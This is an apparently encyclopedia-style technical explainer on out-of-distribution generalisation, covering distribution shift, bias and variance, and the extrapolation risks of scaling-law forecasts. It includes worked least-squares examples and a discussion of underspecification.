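# Out-of-distribution generalisation and the uncertainty of predictions across model scales

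## Distribution shift, prediction error and scaling laws

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a predictor's ability to predict well on cases that differ systematically from those used to build it. The term comes from machine learning, where a program such as a neural network learns to predict by adjusting its internal numbers until they fit a collection of examples. Such a program usually does well on new examples of the same kind, but its accuracy may fall slightly or collapse on examples of a different kind, and it is often impossible to tell from the original examples which will happen. Statisticians call this the problem of extrapolation. For example, a line fitted to measurements taken between 10 and 20 degrees is a poor guide to what happens at 60.

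Developers of large AI models face the same difficulty when they forecast a model's performance. Training a large model is so expensive that they make the forecast beforehand, from a curve fitted to smaller models, and the large model always lies outside the range of the data used to fit the curve.

### Predictors and risk

A predictor is a function f that takes an input x and returns a guess at an outcome y. For a program that sorts pet photographs, x is the photograph and y is "cat" or "dog". A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad the guess is. For example, the loss might be 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, or the squared difference between f(x) and y when y is a quantity. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss, which is the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over all possible cases, weighted by their probability P(x, y).

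Nobody can compute the risk directly, since nobody has every possible case. A developer has n training examples, and training looks for the predictor with the lowest average loss on those:

empirical risk = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Using this average to estimate the risk requires assuming that the training cases and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under this assumption, the empirical risk approaches the true risk as the number of examples grows. If there are enough examples for the predictor's flexibility, the predictor that does best on the sample is then close to the best overall. The usual test of a model, scoring it on examples set aside at random, relies on the same assumption. The score is evidence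 about future cases only to the extent that they come from the same distribution.

### When the target distribution differs

In *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) define the out-of-distribution (OOD) problem as supervised learning in which the target distribution, from which the cases met in use are drawn, differs from the training distribution and is unknown during training. They say this difference often arises because the world changes over time or varies between places, or because the data were collected in a biased way.

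The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an example of biased data collection. A startup was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company collected its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have distinguished the patients from the students almost perfectly, because they differed in age, hormone levels, exercise, diet and drinking, in ways unrelated to the disease. It would also have done very well on samples held out from the same collection. In actual use, both the sick and the healthy people tested would mostly have been older men, so these differences would have disappeared and accuracy would have collapsed.

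Minimising the average training loss does not protect against distribution shift, and arguably makes its effects worse. Liu and colleagues explain that the procedure uses every correlation that helps on the training data, whether or not it holds elsewhere, and that under severe shifts the resulting models can do worse than random guessing.

No method can cope with every possible shift. Suppose photographs of cats and dogs stay the same but their correct labels are swapped. No learner could prepare for the change, or detect it without new labels. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that researchers have to restrict the kind and degree of shift they mean to handle. Every claim that a predictor generalises therefore depends on an assumption about how the target data resemble the training data.

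### Covariate shift and concept shift

The probability of a case with input x and outcome y is P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), where P(x) is how often the input occurs and P(y | x) is how likely the outcome is given that input. A distribution shift is any change in P(x, y). Changes in P(x) and changes in P(y | x) have separate names because they harm predictions in different ways.

In covariate shift, the frequency or range of the inputs changes while the rule P(y | x) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images look different, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. In concept shift, the rule itself changes. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft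 drink names, which vary by region within the United States. A program trained on the drink names used in one region will make mistakes in another, even though the drinks are identical.

The distinction between covariate and concept shift is less clear outside the training range, where it matters most. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) show that the training rule P(y | x) has a definite meaning only for inputs that can occur in training. For any other input, the training distribution is compatible with every possible rule, so the gap between the training rule and the target rule is arbitrary and no sample can estimate it. Chen and Xia propose a measure that pairs target inputs mostly with nearby training inputs and compares the outcomes of each pair. This measure is well defined, but it no longer compares the two rules at the same input. Calling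 the night-time case a covariate shift therefore relies on knowledge about pedestrians that did not come from the daytime pictures.

Domain adaptation and OOD detection share much of this vocabulary with OOD generalisation. In domain adaptation, the developer has some information about the target distribution during training. For example, if a model trained on daytime photographs will be used at night, even unlabelled night-time photographs can show which daytime examples resemble the target and should get more weight. In OOD generalisation, the developer has no such information. OOD detection flags unfamiliar inputs so that the system can reject them or pass them to a human expert. This may keep a bad prediction from reaching the user, but it does not make the model's predictions more accurate.

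### Bias, variance and two kinds of uncertainty

Imagine that a developer repeats the whole fitting procedure many times, each time with a fresh training sample and a fresh random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training), and notes what each resulting predictor returns for one particular input. The answers will scatter. Their variance is the average squared distance from their own mean. Their bias is the gap between that mean and the correct value, which for squared loss is the average outcome at that input. The expected error then splits exactly:

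expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the spread of the outcomes themselves, which no predictor can remove. A straight line fitted to a curved relation has bias no matter how many points it is fitted to. A very flexible curve fitted to a few points has little bias but high variance.

Noise and uncertainty about the right predictor have to be handled differently. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), illustrate noise with a person who measures a table with a ruler and gets a slightly different length each time. Taking more readings does not make the next one less noisy. The notes illustrate model uncertainty with a classifier trained on one hundred dogs and a single cat. It does poorly on cats because it has so little data on them, and more pictures of cats would help. Researchers call these two kinds aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty,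 and often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows with a small example that this definition fails. Someone tosses a fair coin once and hides the result, J. Every training case has input 0, and its outcome is a separate coin toss, independent of J. At input 1, the outcome equals J. Even a million training cases leave the prediction at input 1 at fifty-fifty. Yet there is no noise at input 1, since anyone who knew J would be right every time, and a single observation there would reveal it. A definition that refers to "more data" therefore has to specify where the data come from. Young also analyses a milder version, with some noise at input 1, in which a small share η of the training cases comes from that input. Ordinary sampling then eventually helps, but does almost nothing until the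 number of cases reaches the order of 1/η.

The same construction shows that uncertainty is distinct from variance. At input 1, well-trained predictors would all return fifty per cent, so they would agree perfectly on a prediction that expresses complete uncertainty. Young proves that disagreement among independently trained networks can shrink to zero in this way while the uncertainty stays the same. Disagreement among refits is therefore a warning sign, but agreement is only weak evidence that uncertainty is low.

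### Scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its loss is an average penalty over many tokens, high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Its compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training it. Loss falls as compute rises, often along a remarkably regular curve, which researchers call a scaling law:

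L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C. The floor E is the loss that the curve approaches at unlimited compute. The amplitude A sets the size of the excess loss above the floor, and the exponent α sets how fast that excess shrinks as compute grows. According to *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), under plausible assumptions the floor estimates the entropy of the data, which is the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The floor corresponds to the noise in the error formula above.

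Zhao and Ren (2026) derive in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that, with an exponent of α, ten times the compute multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−α), and halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/α) times the compute. If α is 0.1, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the excess loss, and removing half takes 1,024 times the compute.

Behind the curve in C there is usually a law with two inputs, the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers in the network) and the number of training tokens D:

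L(N, D) = E + F / N^a + G / D^b

The constants F and G set the size of the two excess terms, and a and b are their exponents. Compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so for a fixed amount of compute, a bigger network must train on less text. The best split makes N grow as C^(b/(a+b)), and substituting this back gives the simple law in C with α = ab/(a + b). If a and b are both 0.3, α is 0.15. The single curve therefore describes models with a good balance of network size and text, and badly proportioned models lie above it.

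Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trace the search for such curves to work in the early 1990s on how error falls with more data. Fitting these curves became standard for language models after 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues showed that the models' loss falls predictably with scale over many orders of magnitude. Developers train a series of small models, called pilot runs, fit a curve to their losses, and use it to predict the loss of a larger target run before paying for it. They also use the curves to choose between designs and to divide a budget between parameters and training text.

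OpenAI did this for its language model GPT-4. Shortly after the large run started, it forecast the final loss from runs that used up to 10,000 times less compute, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the forecast as highly accurate. The practice has since spread to other fields. In *Predict before you train* (2026), a scaling law for particle-physics models predicted the loss of five later models to within one per cent, at up to 113 times the largest compute used to fit the law. That error is a percentage of the total loss, so where the floor is a large part of the total, the error is a larger percentage of the loss above the floor. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, write that decisions based on such forecasts cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

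### A scaling law as a predictor outside its range

A fitted scaling law is itself a predictor, with three adjustable parameters where a neural network may have billions. Its training data are the pilot runs, and it predicts a finished model's loss from its scale. The target run lies outside the range of the pilot runs, because the forecast is needed for scales beyond those already tested. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi therefore describe compute budgets outside that range as "out of distribution".

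| | Classifier given new inputs | Scaling law applied to a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Trained network | Fitted curve L(C) |
| Training cases | Labelled photographs | Pilot runs |
| Input | A photograph | Scale, such as compute |
| Outcome | The correct label | The final loss |
| Covariate shift | Unfamiliar photographs, same labelling rule | Larger scale, same curve |
| Concept shift | A changed labelling rule | A changed curve |

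The forecast predicts the large language model's loss. The forecast's error is a separate quantity, the difference between the predicted loss and the loss the model actually reaches. The distribution shift can come from scale alone. Even if the large model trains on the same mixture of documents as the small ones and is evaluated on the same test, the forecast is still an extrapolation because the scale is new.

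The forecaster has one advantage over the developer of a classifier, which is knowing the target input, the planned compute of the target run, in advance. Only the outcome is missing, so by the definitions above the problem is closer to domain adaptation. The advantage is limited because giving more weight to training cases that resemble the target works only if the training distribution includes such cases, and no pilot run has the scale of the target run.

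If one curve holds from the smallest pilot run to the target run, the shift is a covariate shift, and the forecast can go wrong only through errors in the estimates of E, A and α. If the curve changes on the way, the shift is a concept shift, and even perfect estimates from the pilot range would not make the forecast reliable. Zhao and Ren caution that an exponent describes the measured family of models over the fitted interval, and that a different data distribution or training procedure can change both the floor and the slope. Chen and Xia's objection also applies fully here. The pilot runs do not define a curve beyond the largest of them, so they cannot by themselves show which kind of shift will occur. A forecaster who extends the curve is assuming that it continues, perhaps with good reason, based on experience with other models.

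The prediction error of a scaling law also includes noise, bias and variance. Noise makes two pilot runs of equal scale with different seeds end at slightly different losses. Bias comes from fitting a curve of the wrong shape. Variance is the amount the fitted curve changes when the pilot runs are repeated. Lourie and colleagues compared independent fits, each from 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed closely near the data but disagreed widely far beyond it, mostly about the floor that the loss approaches as scale increases.

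A bend in the scaling curve that begins just above the largest pilot run corresponds to Young's hidden coin. More runs at the old sizes would sharpen the estimates of E, A and α but would not reveal the bend, whereas one run at a larger scale might. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly recommends that the runs used to set the margin of error for a larger model should lie along the axis of extrapolation.

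## Why the variance of a prediction grows under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the rule linking inputs to outcomes stays the same, but predictions usually become less certain. Noise in the training data causes small errors in a predictor's parameters, and these errors affect predictions more at some inputs than at others. For a straight-line fit, simple algebra gives the exact size of this effect.

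### A line fitted by least squares

Suppose the true rule is a straight line and each measured outcome adds independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the n training points. That line always passes through the point (x̄, ȳ), where x̄ is the mean of the inputs and ȳ the mean of the outcomes. With a fitted slope b, the prediction at a new input x₀ is therefore

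ŷ(x₀) = ȳ + b · (x₀ − x̄)

A chapter of university course notes, STAT 350's *Prediction and Robustness*, derives the variance from this expression. The mean ȳ of n noisy outcomes has variance σ²/n. The slope b has variance σ²/Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of squared distances of the training inputs from their mean. An error in the slope moves the prediction by that error times (x₀ − x̄), so it contributes (x₀ − x̄)² · σ²/Sxx. The errors in ȳ and b are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

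Var ŷ(x₀) = σ² · [1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx]

Suppose there are four training inputs, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their mean is 1.5, and Sxx is 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 5. The multiplier of σ² is 1/4 = 0.25 at the mean and 0.25 + 2.25/5 = 0.7 at input 3, the edge of the data. It rises to 0.25 + 20.25/5 = 4.3 at input 6, about 17 times its value at the mean.

The prediction is a weighted sum of the four measured outcomes, and the weights explain why its variance grows. At the centre each outcome has a weight of 0.25, so the four noise terms partly cancel. At input 6 the weights are −1.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.6, so a measurement one unit higher at input 3 would raise the prediction by 1.6 units. The squares of these weights add up to 4.3.

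This variance applies to the average outcome at x₀. A single new outcome has its own noise, which adds another σ², so the multipliers become 1.25, 1.7 and 5.3.

Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, another course text, predicts skin cancer deaths in 49 US states from their latitude. The standard error of the predicted average (the square root of its variance) is 2.75 deaths per ten million people at 40 degrees north, close to the states' average latitude of about 39.5, and 7.42 at 28 degrees. This moderate shift almost triples the standard error, but the width of the 95 per cent interval for a single location grows only from about 78 to about 82 deaths, because differences between individual places account for most of that width.

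Both courses tell students to use the formula only inside the observed range, since no data support the straight line beyond it. The multiplier of 4.3 is correct only if the line continues to 6.

The formula applies directly to a simplified scaling law. If the floor E were known, the logarithm of the excess loss would be a linear function of the logarithm of compute. Inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 could stand for four pilot runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and input 6 for a target run with 1,000 times the compute of the largest pilot. If the excess losses varied by 1 per cent across random seeds, the predicted average at the target would have a standard error of about 2 per cent. In practice, forecasters must also estimate the floor, which makes the forecast less certain.

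The location of the training inputs can matter more than their number. Repeating all four measurements would lower the multiplier at input 6 from 4.3 to 2.15. Adding one measurement at input 5 would lower it to about 1.2, because it raises Sxx and moves the mean input closer to 6.

### Many inputs

When the target is a distribution of inputs, we average the prediction variance over that distribution. If the target inputs have mean μ and variance v, the average of (x₀ − x̄)² is (μ − x̄)² + v. Covariate shift can therefore raise the average prediction variance by moving the inputs away from x̄ or by spreading them out, and the effect of either change depends on its size relative to the spread of the training inputs.

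Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, extend this to predictors with many inputs. They work with directions, which are combinations of inputs that vary independently of each other in the training data. For example, height and weight rise together in most groups of people, so one direction might be overall size, with a large variance, and another might be weight for a given height, with a small one. Let sᵢ be the variance of the training inputs along direction i, and tᵢ the variance of the target inputs along the same direction. For d inputs and n training cases, the expected test error of least squares is

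test error = σ² · d/(n − d − 1) · average of (tᵢ/sᵢ)

The result holds when n is greater than d + 1, the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, the target is linear and the relationship between inputs and outcomes does not change. It excludes the noise in the test outcome. Least squares has no bias under these conditions, so the remaining error is all variance. Without a shift, every ratio is 1.

Now suppose there are two directions, with training variances of 1 and 0.01. In the target distribution both variances are 0.505. The total is 1.01 before and after, so by that measure the inputs are no more spread out than they were. The average ratio, however, is

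(0.505/1 + 0.505/0.01)/2 = (0.505 + 50.5)/2 ≈ 25.5

With 103 training cases, covariate shift raises the test error from 0.02σ² to 0.51σ², a factor of 25.5. Nearly all of the increase comes from the second direction. The training inputs hardly vary along that direction, so they provide little information about its coefficient. The error in that coefficient adds little to the test error until the target inputs vary along the same direction.

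More varied training inputs reduce the variance of a prediction, because the training variance is in the denominator. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) gives an exact result of this kind for an estimator that also uses a second data set. Multiplying the variance of the second set's inputs by α in every direction leaves the estimator's bias unchanged and divides the variance it adds by α.

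Splitting varied data into groups loses this advantage. In *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift*, Ramchandran and Mukherjee (2026) compare fitting one model to data from several sources with fitting a model to each source and averaging the predictions. The sources differ only in their average inputs, and the models use ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. They show that the single fit always has lower error when the true coefficients have no preferred direction and each method uses its best penalty. The exception arises without a penalty, when the total number of cases is about equal to the number of inputs. The variance of the single fit then becomes very large, and the separate fits can do better.

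If we split the four inputs into two groups, 0 and 1 in one and 2 and 3 in the other, and fit a line to each, the two lines have variance multipliers of 61 and 25 at input 6. The best weighted average of their predictions has a multiplier of about 17.7, compared with 4.3 for the single line fitted to all four inputs. The average has a higher variance because much of the information about the slope came from the distance between the groups, and fitting each group separately loses that information.

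Some loss from a mismatch between training and target inputs is unavoidable. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) derives the worst-case error rate that no estimator can improve on for any given pair of training and target distributions. It compares this limit with estimators including least squares, ridge regression and, implicitly, gradient descent.

### Harder and easier shifts

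Some shifts reduce error under the same formula. If the training variances stay at 1 and 0.01 but the target variances change to 1.005 and 0.005, the total is still 1.01. The average ratio of target to training variance is now about 0.75, so the error falls by a quarter. The error falls because the target cases vary less along the direction that the predictor has learned badly, and only slightly more along the one it has learned well.

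Tripuraneni and colleagues turn this into a general definition. They rank the directions from the smallest training variance to the largest. A shift is hard, compared with no shift, if the ratio tᵢ/sᵢ never rises along this ranking and the total target variance is at least as large as the total training variance. It is easy if the ratio never falls and the total target variance is no larger than the total training variance. The definition can also compare two shifts, by dividing the target variances of one by those of the other. In least squares, a harder shift never gives a smaller error.

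The definition refers only to the inputs, so in principle a developer could classify a shift before choosing a model. But it is strict, and many pairs of shifts cannot be ranked because some directions get worse while others get better. In one of the paper's examples, the training variances are 0.6, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04, and two shifts reassign these four values to different directions. Neither shift is harder by the definition, and which one causes the larger error depends on the model's size and nonlinear function. For shifts that cannot be ranked against no shift, the paper proves upper and lower bounds on the error, which become looser the more the ratios go up and down along the ranking.

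### Larger models under covariate shift

The main theorems of Tripuraneni and colleagues concern random feature models, which resemble a neural network with one hidden layer. Each feature is a random weighted sum of the inputs passed through a nonlinear function. Training leaves the random weights fixed and adjusts only how much each feature counts in the prediction. A model with more features than training cases is overparameterised, and without a penalty it can fit every training outcome exactly. In the "ridgeless limit", the penalty shrinks to zero.

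The authors calculate the error in the limit where the numbers of inputs, features and training cases all grow in fixed proportion. Simulations with 512 inputs match the calculations well. For overparameterised models in the ridgeless limit, their formula has a simple dependence on the number of features h:

error = a + b · n/(h − n)

The constants a and b depend on the training and target distributions, the noise and the nonlinear function, but not on h. Adding features shrinks the second term, so the error falls towards a on both shifted and unshifted data.

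As the model grows, its error on shifted data is an exact linear function of its error on unshifted data, because h enters both errors only through n/(h − n). Suppose b is 0.10 on unshifted data and 0.15 on shifted data. Increasing the number of features from twice the number of training cases to eleven times that number lowers n/(h − n) from 1 to 0.1. The unshifted error then falls by 0.09 and the shifted error by 0.135, which gives a slope of 1.5. The paper proves that if the total variance of the inputs is unchanged, the slope is at least 1 for a hard shift and at most 1 for an easy one. Researchers have measured similar linear trends in image classifiers.

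A slope above 1 also means that larger models are more robust here, in the sense that the gap between shifted and unshifted error narrows as the model grows. The gap does not have to close, because *a* can be larger on shifted data. The paper finds that even with infinitely many features and the best possible penalty, the error under a harder shift is at least as large as under an easier one.

Several of these results fail when their conditions do:

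- With fewer features than training cases, the relation between the two errors is clearly curved. A small penalty in an overparameterised model, by contrast, bends the line only slightly.
- With very noisy training outcomes, an easy shift can produce a larger error than a hard one. In the cases the authors examined, choosing the best penalty restored the expected order.
- If the shift changes the total variance of the inputs, the bias can rise as features are added.

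A developer would normally choose the penalty using unshifted data. For hard shifts, the error can then rise and fall as the model grows, even though choosing the penalty on the shifted data would make it fall steadily.

The assumption of a linear target is less restrictive than it looks, because the models in this limit can learn only linear functions of the inputs, and many nonlinear targets lead to the same error as a linear one with suitable noise. But this limit also means that the theory describes models that, unlike modern neural networks, do not learn their own features. The assumption of an unchanged rule is essential, because if the true coefficients change, the error gains a term equal to the squared difference between the old and new coefficients, weighted by the target variances. No amount of training data reduces this term.

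That term appears in the decomposition by Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, who drop the requirement that everything grows at the same rate. They study linear predictors with more inputs than training cases. Many such predictors fit the training data exactly, and theirs is the one with the smallest coefficients. They separate k high-variance "signal" directions from a long tail of low-variance "noise" directions. Suppose a shift multiplies the signal variances by α and the noise variances by β. Up to constant factors, the variance of the predictions is then

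α · k/n + β · n/R

R measures how many noise directions there are and how evenly the variance spreads across them. If they all have equal variance, R equals the number of directions.

One experiment used 60 training cases and 10 signal directions, with a shift that doubled the signal variances and cut the noise variances to a tenth. With 100 noise directions, and ignoring constant factors, the formula gives about 0.77 without the shift and 0.39 with it, so the shift helps. With 1,200 noise directions, it gives about 0.22 without the shift and 0.34 with it, so the same shift hurts. The experiment showed this reversal as the number of inputs grew. The earlier definition of hard and easy shifts does not classify this shift as either, because the ratio rises with training variance but the total also rises.

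Mallinar and colleagues saw the same effects in linear predictors on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Blurring the test images lowered the variance of the inputs and improved accuracy, while adding noise raised the variance in the tail and reduced accuracy. Neural networks followed this pattern only when the inputs had more dimensions than there were training cases. With more cases than dimensions, both the "beneficial" and the "harmful" shifts raised the error, although the harmful ones raised it more. Changing the width of the hidden layers made no difference in either case. This limits how far the theorems on overparameterisation apply to practical neural networks, which usually have far more parameters than training cases but fewer input dimensions than cases.

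### Bias from the wrong functional form

The least-squares formulas assume that the predictor has the right form. If it does not, they leave out the bias, which can be much larger than the variance they give.

Suppose the true rule is y = 0.1x² and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. A straight line fitted at inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 is, on average, 0.3x − 0.1. It misses the true curve by 0.1 at each training input, half the standard deviation of the noise, so four measurements would hardly reveal the mistake. At input 6 the line gives 1.7, but the true value is 3.6. The bias is 1.9, while the variance formula gives a standard error of 0.41.

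A more flexible curve removes this bias but increases the variance of the prediction. The table gives the multiplier of σ² for three curves fitted to the same four inputs.

| Fitted curve | At 1.5 (centre) | At 3 (edge) | At 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.25 | 0.70 | 4.3 |
| Quadratic | 0.64 | 0.95 | 94.6 |
| Cubic | 0.64 | 1.00 | 3,821 |

Within the range of the data, the choice of curve makes little difference to the variance. But at input 6, the quadratic's multiplier is 22 times the line's, and the cubic's is almost 900 times the line's. In the example above, the quadratic has no bias at 6 but a standard error of 1.94. Its expected squared error is about 3.78, the same as the line's, so with so few measurements the forecaster would have gained nothing from knowing the correct form.

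When a model's form is wrong, the best available predictor also depends on where the inputs lie. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) builds on this point. If the true function is y = 0.1x², the best straight line has a slope of 0.3 over training inputs between 0 and 3, but about 1.2 around x = 6. Collecting more data between 0 and 3 would bring the fitted slope closer to 0.3, which is wrong near x = 6.

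*Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) reports similar findings for a more flexible method. Ordinary kernel ridge regression, which fits smooth curves with a penalty, still achieves the best possible worst-case rate as long as no input is more than a fixed number of times as common in the target distribution as in training. In a setting where the fitted curves can only approximate the true rule, however, it does not converge to the best approximation for the target. The condition on input frequencies also excludes extrapolation to inputs that never occur in training, because they are infinitely more common in the target.

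### Guarantees outside the training range

General theorems about distribution shift often bound the error on the target distribution by the error on the training distribution plus a distance between the two. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, point out that such bounds are not very informative for large shifts. If each of d inputs ranges from 0 to 1 in training and from 0 to 1 + δ in use, a common measure of distance is about δ√d. With 100 inputs and ranges only 10 per cent wider, this distance is about 1, and collecting more training data does not reduce it.

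In the least-squares formula, the shift multiplies the error instead, so even an error 25.5 times as large goes to zero as training cases accumulate, if the model has the right form. Adcock and colleagues prove a comparable result for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their values on one interval determine how they continue beyond it. In their theorem, the error outside the training range also shrinks towards zero as noise-free data accumulate. This holds for any target distribution within a certain region, even one that does not overlap the training inputs.

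The smoother the function is, the larger that region can be. The theorem assigns each input a number that is small when the function is very smooth in that input, and the sum of these numbers must stay below a limit. If the error is to fall roughly in proportion to 1/n, widening every input's range by 10 per cent requires the sum to be less than about 0.36 of the function's smoothness budget, a constant in the theorem, and doubling every range requires it to be less than about 0.02 of that budget. In experiments on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on simulated fluid flow, the error of neural networks outside the training distribution kept falling with more data, though more slowly than the error inside it.

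This smoothness is an assumption about the true rule that a finite set of noisy training cases cannot establish. Classification needs its own assumption. In *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) consider training data from several domains, such as different hospitals. They can bound the extra error in unseen domains only by assuming that useful features stable across the training domains are also stable in the unseen ones. In their counterexample, every training image of the digit 0 has a red background and every training image of the digit 1 has a blue one, and the colours are swapped in the unseen domains. The training images alone cannot show whether the task is to recognise the digit or the colour.

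## How small changes in data or training lead to different predictions

Covariate shift does the most harm when the target cases vary along a direction in which the training cases hardly varied. A tiny change in the training data, or in the random choices of a training run, can then change a prediction greatly. The model's score on held-out data from the training distribution usually does not reveal this.

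### Two inputs that are almost equal

Suppose a predictor with inputs x₁ and x₂ returns w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on two cases. Both cases have x₁ = 1 and a label of 2, but x₂ is 1.01 in one and 0.99 in the other. Only w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0 fit both cases exactly, so the prediction at the new input (1, 0) is 2.

If the label of the first case rises by 0.01 and the label of the other falls by 0.01, the exact fit becomes w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. The prediction at (1, 0) then drops from 2 to 1, a change 100 times as large as the change in each label. Moving the labels the opposite way gives w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, and a prediction of 3.

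The factor of 100 is easier to see if we rewrite the prediction as

(w₁ + w₂) · x₁ + w₂ · (x₂ − x₁)

In all three fits w₁ + w₂ is 2, so the prediction is 2x₁ + w₂(x₂ − x₁), and the fits agree wherever the two inputs are equal. In training x₂ − x₁ is ±0.01, so label errors of 0.01 can change w₂ by 1. At (1, 0) the difference is −1, so an error in w₂ produces an error of the same size in the prediction. If each label has independent noise with variance σ², the variance formula for a fitted line gives a prediction variance of 0.5σ² at (1, 1) and about 5,000σ² at (1, 0). Scaling laws have a similar weakness, and rounding a fitted parameter can shift a forecast.

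If x₁ and x₂ were exactly equal in every training case, any pair of coefficients that adds up to 2 would fit the data perfectly, and the training procedure would determine which pair the model learned. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which starts from initial parameters and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Here it would never change w₁ − w₂, because that difference has no effect on the loss. Starting from (0, 0), it would end at (1, 1) and predict 1 at the input (1, 0). Starting from (1, −1), it would end at (2, 0) and predict 2. In a neural network, the random seed sets the initial parameters, so the seed would determine the prediction.

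When the inputs differ by 0.01, gradient descent reaches the exact fit from any starting point, but very slowly. With a step size that corrects the sum of the coefficients almost at once, the error in their difference halves only about every 28,000 steps. If training stops early, much of the starting difference remains.

A penalty on large coefficients, as in ridge regression, removes most of the sensitivity. If we add 0.01 times the sum of the squared coefficients to the sum of squared errors, the original labels give a prediction of 1.007 at (1, 0) and the altered labels give 0.997. But if the true rule is y = 2x₁, the correct answer is 2 and both predictions are too low by about 1, so the penalty has reduced variance but added bias.

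### Extrapolation uncertainty

The statisticians Shen and Meinshausen proposed a general measure of how far equally good predictors can disagree outside the training range. Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, adapted it to language models. The measure applies to a class of predictors, such as all networks of a given design. It considers every pair f and g in the class that return identical predictions on the training inputs:

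U(δ) = the largest gap between f(x′) and g(x′), over all such pairs and all inputs x′ within distance δ of the training inputs

For a language model, the input is the text so far, and we can measure its distance from the training inputs by the fewest tokens we would have to change to turn it into a training text. The gap between the two models' predictions is the total variation distance between their distributions for the next token, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of tokens. It ranges from 0 to 1.

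The extrapolation uncertainty U(δ) is zero at δ = 0 and never falls as δ grows. How fast it grows depends on the class. Two straight lines that agree on an interval agree everywhere, so for lines in one input U(δ) is zero at every distance. If the class contains every curve whose slope stays between −3 and 3, one curve can rise from the edge of the data at slope 3 while another falls at slope −3, so U(δ) is 6δ. If the class contains every continuous curve, the disagreement is unbounded at any distance above zero.

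Extrapolation uncertainty compares predictors with each other, not with the true rule, so it is zero for straight lines even when the true rule is curved. It also does not account for label noise. In the example with inputs of 1.01 and 0.99, the two training cases fix both coefficients, so it is zero even though the fit amplifies label errors a hundredfold.

Cen and colleagues use the measure to study language models that randomly alter the text so far before each prediction, in training and in use. One version replaces each token, with probability β, by a random one. They prove that two such models that agree on all training texts can differ by at most 2(1 − β)δ on a text δ tokens away. With β = 0.9 and one unfamiliar token, the limit is 0.2, because the procedure replaces that token nine times out of ten before the model makes its prediction. It also removes most of the useful information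 in the text, so the models can agree closely without being accurate.

Their experiments made a milder change, inserting synonyms at random positions. For a 125-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia text, this raised a score for resemblance to human writing from 0.44 to 0.56 on general web text and from 0.11 to 0.13 on stories written from prompts.

### Underspecification

Training data barely constrain many combinations of a large neural network's parameters. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. When those predictors behave differently on the target distribution, arbitrary choices such as the random seed determine how well the model works in practice.

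Underspecification differs from a conflict between training and deployment. In one example of such a conflict, a skin lesion classifier relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. If the doctors used information that the photograph did not contain, the most accurate predictor on the training distribution had to use the ink, and every well-trained model would have this fault. In an underspecified problem, at least one of the most accurate predictors may rely on the right features, but nothing in the training procedure favours it. Retraining with several seeds helps to tell the two problems apart, because a conflict lowers the performance of all the models together, while underspecification makes them differ from each other.

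D'Amour and colleagues begin with a standard epidemic model. Let I be the number of infected people, S the number still susceptible and N the population. With a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days, infections change at the rate

dI/dt = β · (S/N) · I − I/D

Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine only this difference, not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But in a population of one million, the peak is about 300,000 simultaneous infections when D is 10 and about 15,000 when D is 1.

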